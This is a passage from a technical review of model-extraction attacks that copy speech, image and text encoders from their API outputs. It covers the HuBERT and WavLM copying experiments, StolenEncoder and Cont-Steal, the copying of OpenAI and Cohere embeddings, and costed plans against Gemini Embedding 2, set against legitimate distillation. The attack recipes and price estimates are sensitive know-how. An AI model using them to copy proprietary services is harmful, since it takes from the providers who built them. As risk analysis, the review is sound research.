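The poor result on diarisation probably arose because WavLM's training clips had second voices mixed in, which helps a model learn to tell speakers apart in a conversation. Each LibriSpeech clip contains one person reading aloud, so a copier who sends only those clips never sees how WavLM handles two voices. If this is right, a copier could do better by mixing clips before sending them. Blends of two clips gave a copy with 0 per cent accuracy when used against Afonja and colleagues' classifier, but that classifier, unlike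 WavLM, had learned from single voices.

Six minutes of queries, or thirty twelve-second clips, often left the surrogate worse than it had been after stage one. Training hard on so few examples probably overwrote some of what the surrogate had already learned from the rest of LibriSpeech. A copier limited to so few queries would have done better to send none. The attack would pose little threat to a provider who could limit every customer to a few minutes of audio, but no paying customer would accept that limit.

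Hsu, Li and colleagues also ran the attack without a limit on queries. The resulting copies still performed worse than the target, which suggests that the size of the surrogate was a main limit. Results for DistilHuBERT are consistent with this. When Chang and colleagues cut its training audio from 960 hours to 100, intent accuracy fell by less than two points and word error rate rose by 1.4. A network with two transformer layers seems to learn most of what it can from a modest amount of audio.

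The conditions favored the copier in other ways. The "service" answered every query in full and had no defenses to detect copying or degrade its answers. The targets were public models, and the queries used to copy HuBERT came from the corpus it was trained on, which someone copying a private encoder wouldn't know.

### Audio from somewhere else

Hsu, Li and colleagues tested this last point with two other corpora. WSJ consists of recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, so it is also clean, read English. AISHELL-1 is in Mandarin. Selecting clips cleverly no longer helped with these corpora. This weakens the case for the selection methods, because a copier who doesn't know the target's training data would most want to compensate by choosing queries well.

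DistilHuBERT, for which Chang and colleagues used the same corpora, shows more clearly how much the mismatch itself reduces performance. Their student started with some of HuBERT's weights and was trained on HuBERT's outputs for far more than ten hours of speech, so a copier should expect worse figures than those below.

| Audio used for distillation | Hours | Intent, accuracy (%) | Speaker identification, accuracy (%) | Speech recognition, word error rate (%) |
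|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 94.99 | 73.54 | 13.34 |
| LibriSpeech, subset | 100 | 93.17 | 69.46 | 14.77 |
| WSJ | 81 | 90.22 | 64.14 | 15.59 |
| AISHELL-1 (Mandarin) | 150 | 87.29 | 67.65 | 16.42 |

A model copied using audio in the wrong language is worse, but still useful for some purposes. Using Mandarin audio instead of a similar amount of LibriSpeech lowered intent accuracy by about six points and speaker identification accuracy by less than two. The smaller drop in speaker identification is expected, because voices differ in much the same ways in Mandarin and English. The student trained only on HuBERT's responses to Mandarin still recognised English speech better than a system built on spectral features, which had a word error rate of 23.2 per cent.

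### How good a small copy can get

Authorised compression gives a rough idea of what extraction could achieve, since the compressor has everything an attacker would want. DistilHuBERT has 23.5 million parameters against HuBERT Base's 94.7 million and runs 73 per cent faster. Training it took about 55 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 2,000 processor-hours for HuBERT. This roughly 36-fold saving is a large part of why copying is attractive, although an attacker who follows Hsu, Li and colleagues must also run stage one.

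| Task | Measure (%) | HuBERT Base | DistilHuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | accuracy | 96.30 | 95.98 |
| Intent classification | accuracy | 98.34 | 94.99 |
| Emotion recognition | accuracy | 64.92 | 63.02 |
| Speaker diarisation | error | 5.88 | 6.19 |
| Speaker identification | accuracy | 81.42 | 73.54 |
| Speaker verification | error | 5.11 | 8.55 |
| Speech recognition | word error | 6.42 | 13.37 |
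| Phone recognition | error | 5.41 | 16.27 |

The top four rows are the tasks that Hsu, Li and colleagues used in their main experiments, and they are also the tasks on which DistilHuBERT comes closest to HuBERT. In the bottom four rows, DistilHuBERT is either eight points less accurate than HuBERT or makes 1.7 to 3 times as many errors. The extraction experiment therefore concentrated on tasks that suit a small copy, and its results shouldn't be used to predict how well a copy would handle transcription, which is what many buyers of speech technology want.

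The shape of the network is part of the trouble. In *DiceHuBERT*, Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues (2025) compared students with few layers to students that keep all twelve of HuBERT's layers but make each one narrower. A two-layer student with 23 million parameters had a word error rate of 13.2 per cent, while a twelve-layer student at half the width, with 26 million parameters, had a rate of 8.0 per cent. Even a twelve-layer student with 9 million parameters beat the two-layer one on three of four tasks, the exception being speaker identification. Chi and colleagues explain the gap partly by the fact that a shallow student has few layers to contribute to SUPERB's weighted sum.

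Hsu, Li and colleagues used a two-layer surrogate, following DistilHuBERT. An attacker in 2026 would choose a deep, narrow one and would probably get a better copy from the same ten hours of speech. The queries might not close a larger share of the gap to the original model, though, because the deep surrogate would also perform much better before the attacker sent any.

DiceHuBERT also changes how the student learns. Chi and colleagues train it on HuBERT's own prediction task, using clusters made from the output of one HuBERT layer, instead of training it to match HuBERT's vectors. With the same narrow student and the same teacher, this gave a word error rate of 8.0 per cent, against 10.0 for matching vectors, and better results on the other three tasks.

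This result doesn't fit well with the idea that richer outputs teach a copier more. If there are 500 clusters, as in HuBERT's second round, a cluster number carries at most 9 bits per frame, yet the student learned more from it than from full vectors. Rich outputs may matter mainly when queries are scarce. Chi and colleagues had HuBERT's outputs for all 960 hours, and at that scale it seems to matter more that the student must guess hidden frames, which teaches it something about how speech is structured. Their vector-matching student also received audio with gaps, but its task was still to reproduce coordinates. An outsider could use the same method by clustering the representations that a service returns. The method needs only one layer, but nobody has tried it with ten hours of audio.

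### A small model with no teacher

Chi and colleagues also trained the narrow student from scratch on LibriSpeech, using HuBERT's own two-round procedure without HuBERT as a teacher. They say that all earlier work on compressing HuBERT had left out this comparison. This model did better on speech recognition and speaker verification than every earlier distilled student they compared it with. It outperformed DistilHuBERT on all four tasks they tested, with a word error rate of 8.4 per cent compared with DistilHuBERT's 13.4.

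So for several years researchers had been distilling HuBERT into models that were worse, in important respects, than ones they could have trained on the same public audio without it. The comparison with DistilHuBERT isn't quite fair, because one network is deep and the other shallow. But a copier wants the best model for a given effort, and training one without HuBERT may achieve that better than copying a target like HuBERT Base.

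DiceHuBERT does improve on the untaught model. The gap measure used above for WavLM can be applied here as well.

| Task | Measure (%) | Small model, no teacher | DiceHuBERT | HuBERT Base | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone recognition | error | 7.91 | 6.23 | 5.41 | 67 |
| Speaker identification | accuracy | 77.40 | 79.23 | 81.42 | 46 |
| Speech recognition | word error | 8.44 | 7.64 | 6.42 | 40 |
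| Speaker verification | error | 5.32 | 5.25 | 5.11 | 33 |

With full access to the teacher and its outputs for 960 hours of audio, the best distilled HuBERT in this comparison closed between a third and two thirds of the gap. Hsu, Li and colleagues' attack closed 55 to 68 per cent of the gap on three tasks with a hundredth of the audio, but this doesn't show that it did as well. The tasks and the target are different, and a weak two-layer baseline leaves a wide gap whose first half is easy to close. The gaps in this table are small in absolute terms, with less than a quarter of a point in speaker verification, for example.

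*Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (September 2026) makes a similar comparison and also finds a modest benefit. It compares a distilled encoder with one of the same size trained independently. The average word error rate was 11.90 per cent with a teacher and 12.36 without. The teacher lowered the rate by about one point on recordings of company earnings calls (23.99 against 25.04) and by 0.14 of a point on clean read speech. If this holds generally, a copier gains most from the target's outputs on difficult audio, where their own small model has had too little to learn from. LibriSpeech, though convenient, would then be a poor choice of queries.

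Chi and colleagues' results with HuBERT Large, which was trained on 60,000 hours of audio, are discouraging for anyone hoping to gain more by copying a model that has learned something that can't be learned from public audio. With HuBERT Large as the teacher instead of HuBERT Base, the student's word error rate fell from 7.6 to 6.9 per cent. But its speaker identification accuracy also fell, from 79.2 to 76.4 per cent, although HuBERT Large itself scores 90.3. Chi and colleagues suspect that the single layer they used for the clusters left out what the other 23 layers contribute. The student, with 26 million parameters, may also be too small to learn much more than HuBERT Base already provides.

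The student can outperform its teacher, however. When the teacher was first-round HuBERT, trained on crude acoustic clusters, the student beat it on all four tasks with about a quarter of the parameters. HuBERT's second round improves on its first for the same reason. In both cases, a new network learns more useful representations than the network that produced its training targets.

### What the owner can do that a copier cannot

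Someone authorised to compress a model can query it without limit, use its original training data, read any layer and start from its weights. How much starting from the weights helps depends on how much of the network they keep.

DistilHuBERT starts with the weights of HuBERT's convolutional layers and first two transformer layers. When Chang and colleagues started from random weights instead, intent accuracy fell from 95.0 to 94.2 per cent and the word error rate rose by less than 0.1 of a point, while speaker identification improved slightly. With hundreds of hours of the teacher's outputs, a two-layer student performs about as well from random weights as from HuBERT's. The attack's first stage, which trains the surrogate's initial weights on public audio, presumably matters more when there are only ten hours of outputs.

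Other compression methods work directly on the weights instead of using distillation, so an outsider can't use them. *Towards Data-free and Training-free Compression for Speech Foundation Models Using Parameter Clustering* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs neither data nor training. The method merges parts of the network whose weights are similar, such as attention heads, replacing each group with its average. In a version of HuBERT Large that could already transcribe speech, a 20 per cent cut in size raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, and a 50 per cent cut raised it to 41 per cent. After only three passes over 100 hours of transcribed speech, the half-size model's error rate fell to 5.1 per cent, so the damaged weights still contained most of what the model had learned.

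The most recent results come from pruning, which removes weights altogether. *Towards High-performance and Fine-grained SSL Speech Foundation Models Pruning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that learns a threshold for each part of the network during training and sets weights below it to zero. The method removed 80 per cent of the weights in the transformer's linear layers from wav2vec 2.0 Base, and 70 per cent from HuBERT Large, with no statistically significant rise in word error rate. Because the remaining weights are scattered irregularly, the pruned models run little faster on ordinary hardware. Removing whole attention heads and neurons made the two models up to 1.6 and 1.9 times faster, but is more likely to remove something important.

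Those figures are for models trained to transcribe. Xu and colleagues combined pruning with distillation for general-purpose encoders. On SUPERB, their method beat DPHuBERT, an earlier method that also combines the two, on eight or nine of the ten tasks, depending on the model. An 80 per cent cut leaves wav2vec 2.0 Base with a little over a quarter of its 95 million parameters, about as many as DiceHuBERT has. A small network can therefore keep nearly all of a large one's performance on one task, at least when its builder can prune it from the original.

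*The Voice on the Line* (Zolkepli, 2026) compares outputs and weights more directly, in a voice isolator, a system that removes other people's voices from a phone call. Zolkepli tried WavLM Large's outputs in several ways, including as a teacher, and found no gain from any of them. Putting WavLM's weights inside the isolator and training them with the rest lowered the average word error rate on four development sets from 11.44 to 10.55 per cent. His explanation is that a student learns WavLM's outputs on the calls it hears, not what WavLM learned from 94,000 hours of audio. He also trained a student from scratch to imitate one of WavLM's layers, but an adapted copy of WavLM that kept its weights overtook the student within a thousand training steps.

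This is an imperfect test of extraction because the isolator has to work live, so the student could use only past audio, whereas WavLM normally uses the whole recording. Still, it is the best available evidence that a copier who can match an encoder's outputs on some recordings may not have acquired what made the encoder valuable.

The finished isolator was much easier to copy than the encoder inside it. Zolkepli distilled the 555-million-parameter system into a 22-million-parameter model without WavLM. A model of that size had an error rate of 12.14 per cent when trained from scratch and 10.66 per cent when trained with the full system as its teacher. The full system's error rate was 10.49 per cent, so distillation closed 90 per cent of the gap. The student started with some of the teacher's weights, so an outsider might not do as well. But the student only had to learn one job, and the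 training calls were examples of that job.

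## Experiments on image and text encoders

Since only one group has copied a large speech encoder, most of the evidence about the risk comes from image and text encoders. Three papers from 2022 describe attacks on image encoders, and in 2024 researchers copied text-embedding models that OpenAI and Cohere were selling. The image experiments are now dated. Their targets were mostly small networks, and several processed photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Newer results come mainly from researchers who legitimately compress text encoders using only the encoders' outputs, as an attacker would.

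### Matching the vectors directly

SimCLR trains an encoder with a small extra network on top, the projection head. The training loss compares the head's outputs, but the developer discards the head after training, so customers receive the encoder's vectors instead. Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether a copier needs the head. In what they call direct extraction, the copier ignores the head and trains the surrogate to match the vectors that the service returns. Alternatively, the copier can rebuild the head by sending the service two altered versions of each image and training a new head to give matching outputs for both. The copier then passes the target's and the surrogate's vectors through this head before comparing them. They also tested an easier case for the copier, in which the provider gives access to the real head.

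| Accuracy after 9,000 queries, per cent | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 79.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Direct extraction | 76.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Rebuilt head | 59.9 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| Real head | 75.6 | 65.0 | 69.8 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the three methods used different loss functions, and rebuilding the head did help with some of them. Still, the simplest method was good enough, and it requires no knowledge of how the provider trained the encoder. An attacker copying HuBERT can probably also ignore the projection used to train it.

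The choice of loss made more difference. Mean squared error compares each of the surrogate's vectors only with the target's vector for the same image. With InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, the surrogate must also tell the images in a training batch apart. For image i the loss is

ℓᵢ = − log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) ],

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the surrogate's and the target's vectors, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over the batch. Suppose a batch contains a cat and a lorry, and the target gives them vectors of equal length that lie close together. A surrogate that outputs the midpoint for both has a small squared error. Its InfoNCE loss is log 2 per image, no better than guessing which image is which.

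Squared error worked better than InfoNCE only when there were few queries. When Dziedzic and colleagues queried the CIFAR10 encoder with 1,000 photographs of house numbers, the copies reached 43.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 with squared error and 38.6 per cent with InfoNCE. With 50,000 photographs, they reached 61.6 per cent with squared error and 71.8 per cent with InfoNCE. The loss in the speech attack is closer to squared error because it compares each frame only with its own target, and that may be the right choice for a budget of ten hours.

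The largest target in these experiments was a public encoder that was trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and outputs 2,048 numbers per image. The copies described below were trained with the InfoNCE loss.

| Task | Target (%) | Copy, 50,000 queries (%) | Copy, 250,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 91.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 |
| STL10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 94.9 | 64.9 | 85.8 |
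| CIFAR10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.3 | 65.2 | 80.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 79.4 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 71.5 | 35.1 | 57.0 |

With 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the number of images in the target's training set, the copy is within two points of the target on clothing but more than 14 points behind on CIFAR100. Accuracy on clothing is a weak measure of the copy's quality, because the copy already scored 88.5 per cent on clothing after 50,000 queries, when it had only half the target's accuracy on CIFAR100. Individual figures are also noisy. With 200,000 queries the copy scored 48.3 per cent on house numbers, worse than with 50,000.

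These queries came from the target's own training images, but that probably didn't give the copier a large advantage. In the runs with 50,000 queries, ImageNet photographs outside the target's training set gave nearly the same result (35.3 per cent on CIFAR100, against 35.1 with the training images). Small CIFAR10 photographs were a worse substitute and lowered accuracy on STL10 from 64.9 to 56.8 per cent.

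### Paying once for each image

An attacker with few images can make more by flipping them, shifting their colours or turning them grey. The obvious approach is to query the target for the vector of each altered version. If the surrogate trains for e passes over n images, with a new version of each image in every pass, this takes (e + 1)n queries, including those for the originals.

Liu and colleagues found a way to pay for only n. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar vectors for an image x and an altered version A(x), so in StolenEncoder the copier reuses the answer for x as the answer for A(x). The loss is

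L = (1/n) Σ [ d(f(x), f̂(x)) + λ d(f(x), f̂(A(x))) ],

where f is the target, f̂ the surrogate, d the distance between two vectors, and λ a weight, which they set to 20. Both terms need only f(x), which the copier buys once and stores.

They tested this on a CIFAR10 encoder, with 2,500 ImageNet photographs as queries and traffic-sign recognition as the downstream task.

| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs (%) |
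|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 80.7 |
| Trained on the 2,500 images without the target | 0 | 71.4 |
| Copy, no altered images | 2,500 | 51.5 |
| Copy, target queried for every altered image | 252,500 | 79.1 |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2 |

Querying the target for every altered image took a hundred times as many queries and did not improve the copy. Leaving the altered images out made the copy much worse than an encoder made without using the target. The result with six minutes of speech was similar.

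StolenEncoder closed 84 per cent of the gap between the unqueried encoder and the target, by the measure used earlier for WavLM. This figure overstates the attack's success, because the unqueried encoder learned from only 2,500 images. A copier could train on all of ImageNet before sending any queries, as Hsu, Li and colleagues did with LibriSpeech, and the gap would be smaller.

Liu and colleagues also attacked two better-known encoders. They used 113,000 queries to copy the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They knew nothing about the design of the second encoder, which Clarifai was selling as a service for $3.20 per 1,000 queries, and copied it with 5,000 queries.

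| Accuracy, per cent | CLIP | Copy of CLIP | Clarifai | Copy of Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.2 |
| SVHN | 70.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Traffic signs | 80.5 | 74.5 | 61.0 | 58.2 |

The copy of CLIP reached at least 93 per cent of the target's accuracy on every task. Training it took 53.9 hours on one graphics processor, while OpenAI had used 592 processors for 432 hours, or nearly 5,000 times as many processor-hours. Copying Clarifai's encoder cost $16 in queries, while paying Clarifai to encode each of the roughly 291,000 training and test images for the four tasks once cost $931.60.

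The savings are real, but the four tasks are a poor test of what the copies learned. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the encoder trained without any queries already had 89 per cent of its target's accuracy on traffic signs, so 93 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. That encoder's accuracy of 71.4 per cent was also ten points higher than that of Clarifai's commercial encoder, although the images were of different sizes. Traffic sign recognition was presumably not what Clarifai's customers were paying for. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the copy of CLIP could match pictures to written descriptions, which is CLIP's main attraction.

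### Using the other images in the batch

Sha and colleagues extend the contrastive idea in an attack called Cont-Steal. They add the surrogate's own vectors for the other images in the batch to the InfoNCE loss as extra wrong answers. The denominator gains the term Σ exp(sim(sᵢ, sⱼ)/τ), summed over every j other than i, which pushes the surrogate's vectors for different images apart. In one test, removing this term cut the surrogate's agreement with the target from 82 to 31 per cent.

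One experiment compared Cont-Steal with other attacks on a CIFAR10 encoder. When the queries were CIFAR10 images, agreement ranged only from 79 per cent for plain squared error to 85 per cent for Cont-Steal. With STL10 photographs, squared error fell to 50 per cent, while StolenEncoder reached 77, InfoNCE 81 and Cont-Steal 83. The more elaborate methods therefore help most when the attacker lacks data like the target's.

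Cont-Steal may need more queries than Sha and colleagues' $10 estimate implies. The estimate covers 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand, but the published algorithm sends the target newly altered images on every pass through the data. A copier who made 100 passes over 10,000 images and bought fresh answers each time would pay $1,000. A successor, *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023), queries the target with several patches of each image and averages the resulting vectors. The surrogate learns to match this average in both direction and length. The average is presumably more stable than the vector for any one patch, but it requires several queries per image.

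### Text encoders on sale

Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two then-flagship commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. Earlier tests on text encoders assumed that the copier knew the target's architecture and training data. Tamber and colleagues knew neither, though they guessed from a public file that Cohere's model was a version of BERT, a widely used language model.

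Both services turn a text into one vector, with 3,072 numbers for OpenAI and 1,024 for Cohere. Customers use the services mainly for search. The encoder turns each document into a vector once, and each query when it arrives. The search engine then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

Tamber and colleagues collected vectors for about 8.7 million texts from MS MARCO, a public set of web passages and search queries, at an estimated cost of $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They started from public BERT models and trained them to produce vectors with the same direction as the service's. Training the larger version took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 in total.

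They tested the copies on BEIR, a collection of search tests in fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Who encodes what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Service encodes queries and documents | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Copy encodes queries, service encodes documents | 51.9 | 47.4 |
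| Service encodes queries, copy encodes documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Copy encodes queries and documents | 47.1 | 46.7 |

The copy of Cohere's model performs almost as well as the original in the mixed setting, where the copy encodes only the queries. But the customer must still pay Cohere to encode the documents, including any new ones, so the copy saves money only on searches. When the copy encodes both documents and queries, its score drops to 89 per cent of Cohere's. The mixed setting helped much less with OpenAI's model, where the copy was worse at encoding queries than documents.

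The average scores for full replacement hide large differences between tests. On tests drawn from MS MARCO itself, the copy of Cohere's model slightly outscored the original, 71.8 to 71.1. On a BEIR test that involves finding evidence for factual claims, the copy scored 70.7 and the original 89.0. The copy had learned how the encoder handles ordinary web text and search queries, but much less about how it handles other text.

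Anyone who wanted a complete replacement would have done better to use an open model than to copy a commercial one. Tamber and colleagues note that Arctic-embed, an openly available model built on the smaller BERT, scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tests, compared with 55.0 for Cohere's model and 55.4 for OpenAI's. Copying makes more sense for a customer who already has millions of documents encoded by Cohere. A different encoder, however good, could not be used to search them because its vectors would be incompatible with the stored ones.

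Cohere's model was also easier to copy. With 100,000 texts, a little over 1 per cent of the data, a copy of it scored 67.5 on the MS MARCO tests, while a copy of OpenAI's scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that their copy had the same starting point as Cohere's model, since both seem to descend from BERT. The same may apply to speech, where a copier could start from the same weights as a company that adapts a public encoder such as WavLM. Cohere had also published its vectors for MS MARCO, so a copier could have got most of the training data for free.

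Cont-Steal's loss did worse here than plain cosine distance. With 100,000 texts, cosine distance averaged 52.1 over six tests, while Cont-Steal's loss averaged 47.1 or 21.2, depending on the temperature. Sha and colleagues hadn't stated the temperature they used, and another value might do better. Tamber and colleagues also suggest that pushing vectors apart is harmful when the texts in a batch are similar.

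A copier can also learn from two providers at once. Tamber and colleagues joined the OpenAI and Cohere vectors end to end and trained one surrogate on the result. It averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 and 55.0 for surrogates trained on one provider's vectors. Both original services still scored higher.

### Copying by permission in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence on copying from outputs comes from ordinary distillation. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained a student with 23 million parameters to copy a version of Arctic-embed with 109 million. They had full access to the teacher but used only its output vectors, for about 6.4 million texts. The loss was only the distance between the two models' vectors. Training took 100 hours on one graphics processor.

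The teacher scored 56.1 on BEIR. The student scored 53.9 alone (96.1 per cent of the teacher's score) and 54.8 when the teacher encoded the documents (97.7 per cent). These averages cover fewer tests than those of Tamber and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

The study also has a good baseline, a 23-million-parameter model that Arctic-embed's developers had trained on the same data and by the same procedure as the teacher. It scored 50.9, so distillation closed 58 per cent of the gap between a small model trained the normal way and the large one. Vujanic and Rückstieß conclude that a small network can imitate a well-organised vector space more easily than it can build one. This is bad for providers, because that organisation is what they train their models to produce.

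The student did this well without matching the teacher very closely. All vectors have length one, and the student's were on average about 0.3 away from the teacher's, an angle of roughly 17 degrees. Search still works with errors of this size as long as the right documents remain the closest. Vujanic and Rückstieß also tried losses that use the teacher's internal layers and attention patterns, which no customer could see, and found no improvement. An outsider who can pay for the queries may therefore be able to copy this kind of model almost as well as its owner could.

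Several papers from 2026 rely on the same approach. *TALAS* (2026) describes a way to train students from stored sentence vectors alone, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training. *NanoVDR* (2026) applies the mixed setting to searching images of pages. A two-billion-parameter teacher encodes the pages, and a 70-million-parameter student learns to encode the written queries without seeing an image. In *DistilVDR* (2026), a second student encodes the pages instead of the teacher. Work on hostile copying has turned to getting past defences. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a network to restore vectors that a provider has deliberately distorted.

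### What carries over to speech

As with speech models, copies of image and text encoders perform almost as well as the target on easy tasks and familiar inputs, but much worse on difficult or unfamiliar ones.

HuBERT returns more data per query than the services and targets above, which return one vector per image or text. A twelve-second clip yields about 600 vectors from each layer, so ten hours of speech yields 1.8 million vectors per layer, far more than the 5,000 in the Clarifai attack and about a fifth of the number that Tamber and colleagues bought from each provider. Neighbouring speech frames are much alike, so these vectors carry less information than 1.8 million independent ones would, but ten hours is a larger query budget than it sounds.

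Small errors also matter more in a sequence. A search engine compares whole texts, and a keyword spotter averages its vectors over the clip, so many errors cancel out or don't matter. Transcription depends on getting each sound right at the moment it occurs. This may be why DistilHuBERT nearly equals HuBERT at keyword spotting yet makes twice as many word errors. The 96 per cent that LEAF retains is probably a better guide to copying a speech encoder for search or classification than for transcription.

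StolenEncoder's main way of saving queries may not work with speech. It depends on the target giving nearly the same vector for an input and an altered version of it, which contrastive training encourages. HuBERT is trained to fill gaps in its input instead. MAE, an image encoder that also learns by filling gaps, was the hardest to copy of those Sha and colleagues tested. With STL10 queries, Cont-Steal's copy agreed with MAE on 62 per cent of images, compared with 91 per cent for CLIP and 94 per cent for a third large encoder. An attack using plain squared error and no altered images also did worst on MAE, so the alterations can't be the whole explanation. Because the test included only one such encoder, it is hard to know whether gap-filling itself makes copying harder.

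Some alterations would suit speech better than others. Speeding up a clip changes the number of frames, so the stored vectors no longer line up with the new audio. Adding background noise keeps the timing, and WavLM was trained on noisy clips with labels taken from the clean speech. An attacker could plausibly buy WavLM's output for a clean clip and reuse it for many noisy versions, though nobody seems to have tried this.

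Speaker information complicates the choice further. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is turned grey, so an encoder that ignores the change loses little. Raising the pitch of a recording keeps the words but changes the voice. A surrogate trained to give the same vectors for both recordings would learn to ignore pitch, which might not hurt transcription but would damage speaker identification and emotion recognition. The attacker would have to decide in advance which tasks the copy is for, and would lose some of the benefit of copying a general-purpose encoder.

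Contrastive losses raise a similar problem. If the negative examples for a frame include other frames from the same clip, the surrogate learns to separate vectors that share a speaker and may fail to encode what they have in common. Drawing negatives only from other clips would avoid this, but the surrogate could then rule out many of them by voice alone and learn less about the words.

The results for images and text should apply most directly to a speech service that returns one vector per clip. An attacker could use the methods that worked on Clarifai and Cohere almost unchanged. But averaging 600 frames into one vector preserves what stays constant, such as the voice, and loses the order of the sounds, so the copied model would be able to recognise speakers but not transcribe what they say.

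## What speech services return today, and a voice model trained on their output

Hsu, Li and colleagues copied HuBERT and WavLM in 2022, assuming a service that returns frame-by-frame vectors from several layers. Google now sells speech representations, but its service returns one vector per recording. Other speech services return a transcript, a label or, for text-to-speech, an audio file. A copier can learn very different things from each of these outputs.

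### One vector for a whole recording

Gemini Embedding 2 accepts text, images, video, PDFs and audio. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced it in March 2026 in *Gemini Embedding 2* and wrote that it embeds audio without transcribing it first. It returns a vector of 3,072 numbers by default, and according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page, customers can ask for as few as 128. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2* documentation limits each request to one audio file of up to 180 seconds.

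Google charges $6.50 per million audio tokens, which it converts to $0.00016 per second. Ten hours (36,000 seconds) of speech, the amount used for the best-known results on WavLM, would cost $5.76. All 960 hours of LibriSpeech would cost about $553. Batch processing halves both costs.

Money is therefore no obstacle to repeating the 2022 attack. The trouble is how little comes back.

| What the service returns | Amount for 15.6 seconds of speech |
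|---|---|
| Three layers of HuBERT Base, as assumed in 2022 | 1,797,120 numbers |
| One vector from Gemini Embedding 2 | 3,072 numbers |
| A transcript | about 42 words |
| One of 12 keywords | at most 3.6 bits |

The three layers hold 585 times as many numbers as the single vector. The attack's loss also compares the surrogate and the target at every 20-millisecond frame, which is impossible with one vector per clip. A copier would have to combine the surrogate's frames into one vector and match the result to the target's vector, much as researchers did with Clarifai's image encoder and Cohere's text encoder. Ten hours of speech in 15.6-second clips gives about 2,300 vectors, less than half the number used against Clarifai.

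Shorter clips would help. Because the price depends on duration, ten hours cut into one-second pieces should still cost $5.76, unless Google has a minimum charge, and would return 36,000 vectors. Overlapping pieces might even recover some of the timing. Suppose the service simply averaged 50 frame vectors, h₁ to h₅₀, for each second of audio. A second query that starts one frame later would cover h₂ to h₅₁, and the difference between the two answers would be

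v₂ − v₁ = (h₅₁ − h₁) / 50.

A copier who knew h₁ could calculate h₅₁ and continue from there. Sending a one-second query starting at every frame of ten hours of speech would take 1.8 million requests and cost $288. This wouldn't work exactly, because a large encoder almost certainly does something more complicated than averaging, but it suggests that returning one vector per clip protects the detail less well than the table implies.

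Copying on the scale of the text experiments would cost much more. Tamber and colleagues bought vectors for 8.7 million texts from OpenAI for about $88. At Google's price, the same number of twelve-second clips would cost about $16,700.

It may be cheaper to train a copy on text vectors, because Gemini Embedding 2 puts text and audio in the same space. If it does this well, the vector for a recording lies near the vector for its transcript. Google charges $0.20 per million tokens for text, and a twelve-second clip contains about 33 words, or roughly 45 tokens, so embedding its transcript costs about 1/200 as much as embedding its audio. Someone with transcribed recordings could buy the transcripts' vectors and train a speech encoder to produce them from the audio. The copy could search speech by topic, but it would have learned nothing from the service about voices or emotion.

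### Learning from transcripts

Speech researchers routinely train one recogniser on transcripts made by another, which they call pseudo-labels. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) used them to shrink Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. Whisper large-v2 transcribed almost 22,000 hours of public recordings, and they trained a student model about half its size on the transcripts. On four test sets unlike the training data, the student had an average word error rate of 10.1 per cent, against 9.1 for Whisper, and ran 5.8 times faster. On long recordings their error rates were about equal, at 11.6 per cent for the student and 11.7 for Whisper.

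Gandhi and colleagues also trained students on smaller amounts of audio. The error rates below come from three sets of recordings unlike the training data. They are lower than the test results above because those came from different recordings.

| Hours of audio | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 435 | 13.8 |
| 871 | 10.5 |
| 1,742 | 9.2 |
| 3,483 | 7.8 |
| 6,966 | 7.7 |
| 13,933 | 7.4 |
| 21,770 | 7.4 |
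| Whisper itself | 5.3 |

Most of the improvement comes within the first 3,500 hours, which are affordable to transcribe. Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, costs $1 per million tokens of audio input and $3 per million tokens of output. If each second of speech counts as 25 tokens, transcribing an hour costs about 13 cents, and 3,500 hours about $440.

A provider would gain little protection by returning only the text. When Gandhi and colleagues trained the student on Whisper's probabilities for each possible next token as well as its text, the error rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding Whisper's internal vectors made almost no difference. Vujanic and Rückstieß found much the same with text encoders.

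However, an outsider couldn't have run this experiment on a private recogniser, because the student reused all of Whisper's encoder weights unchanged. Gandhi and colleagues shrank only the decoder, which writes the text, from 32 layers to two. When they also cut the encoder to 16 layers, the error rate rose from 7.4 to 10.5 per cent. They also had human transcripts of their recordings, and discarded any clip where Whisper's transcript differed from the human one by more than 10 per cent, which removed 45 per cent of the data.

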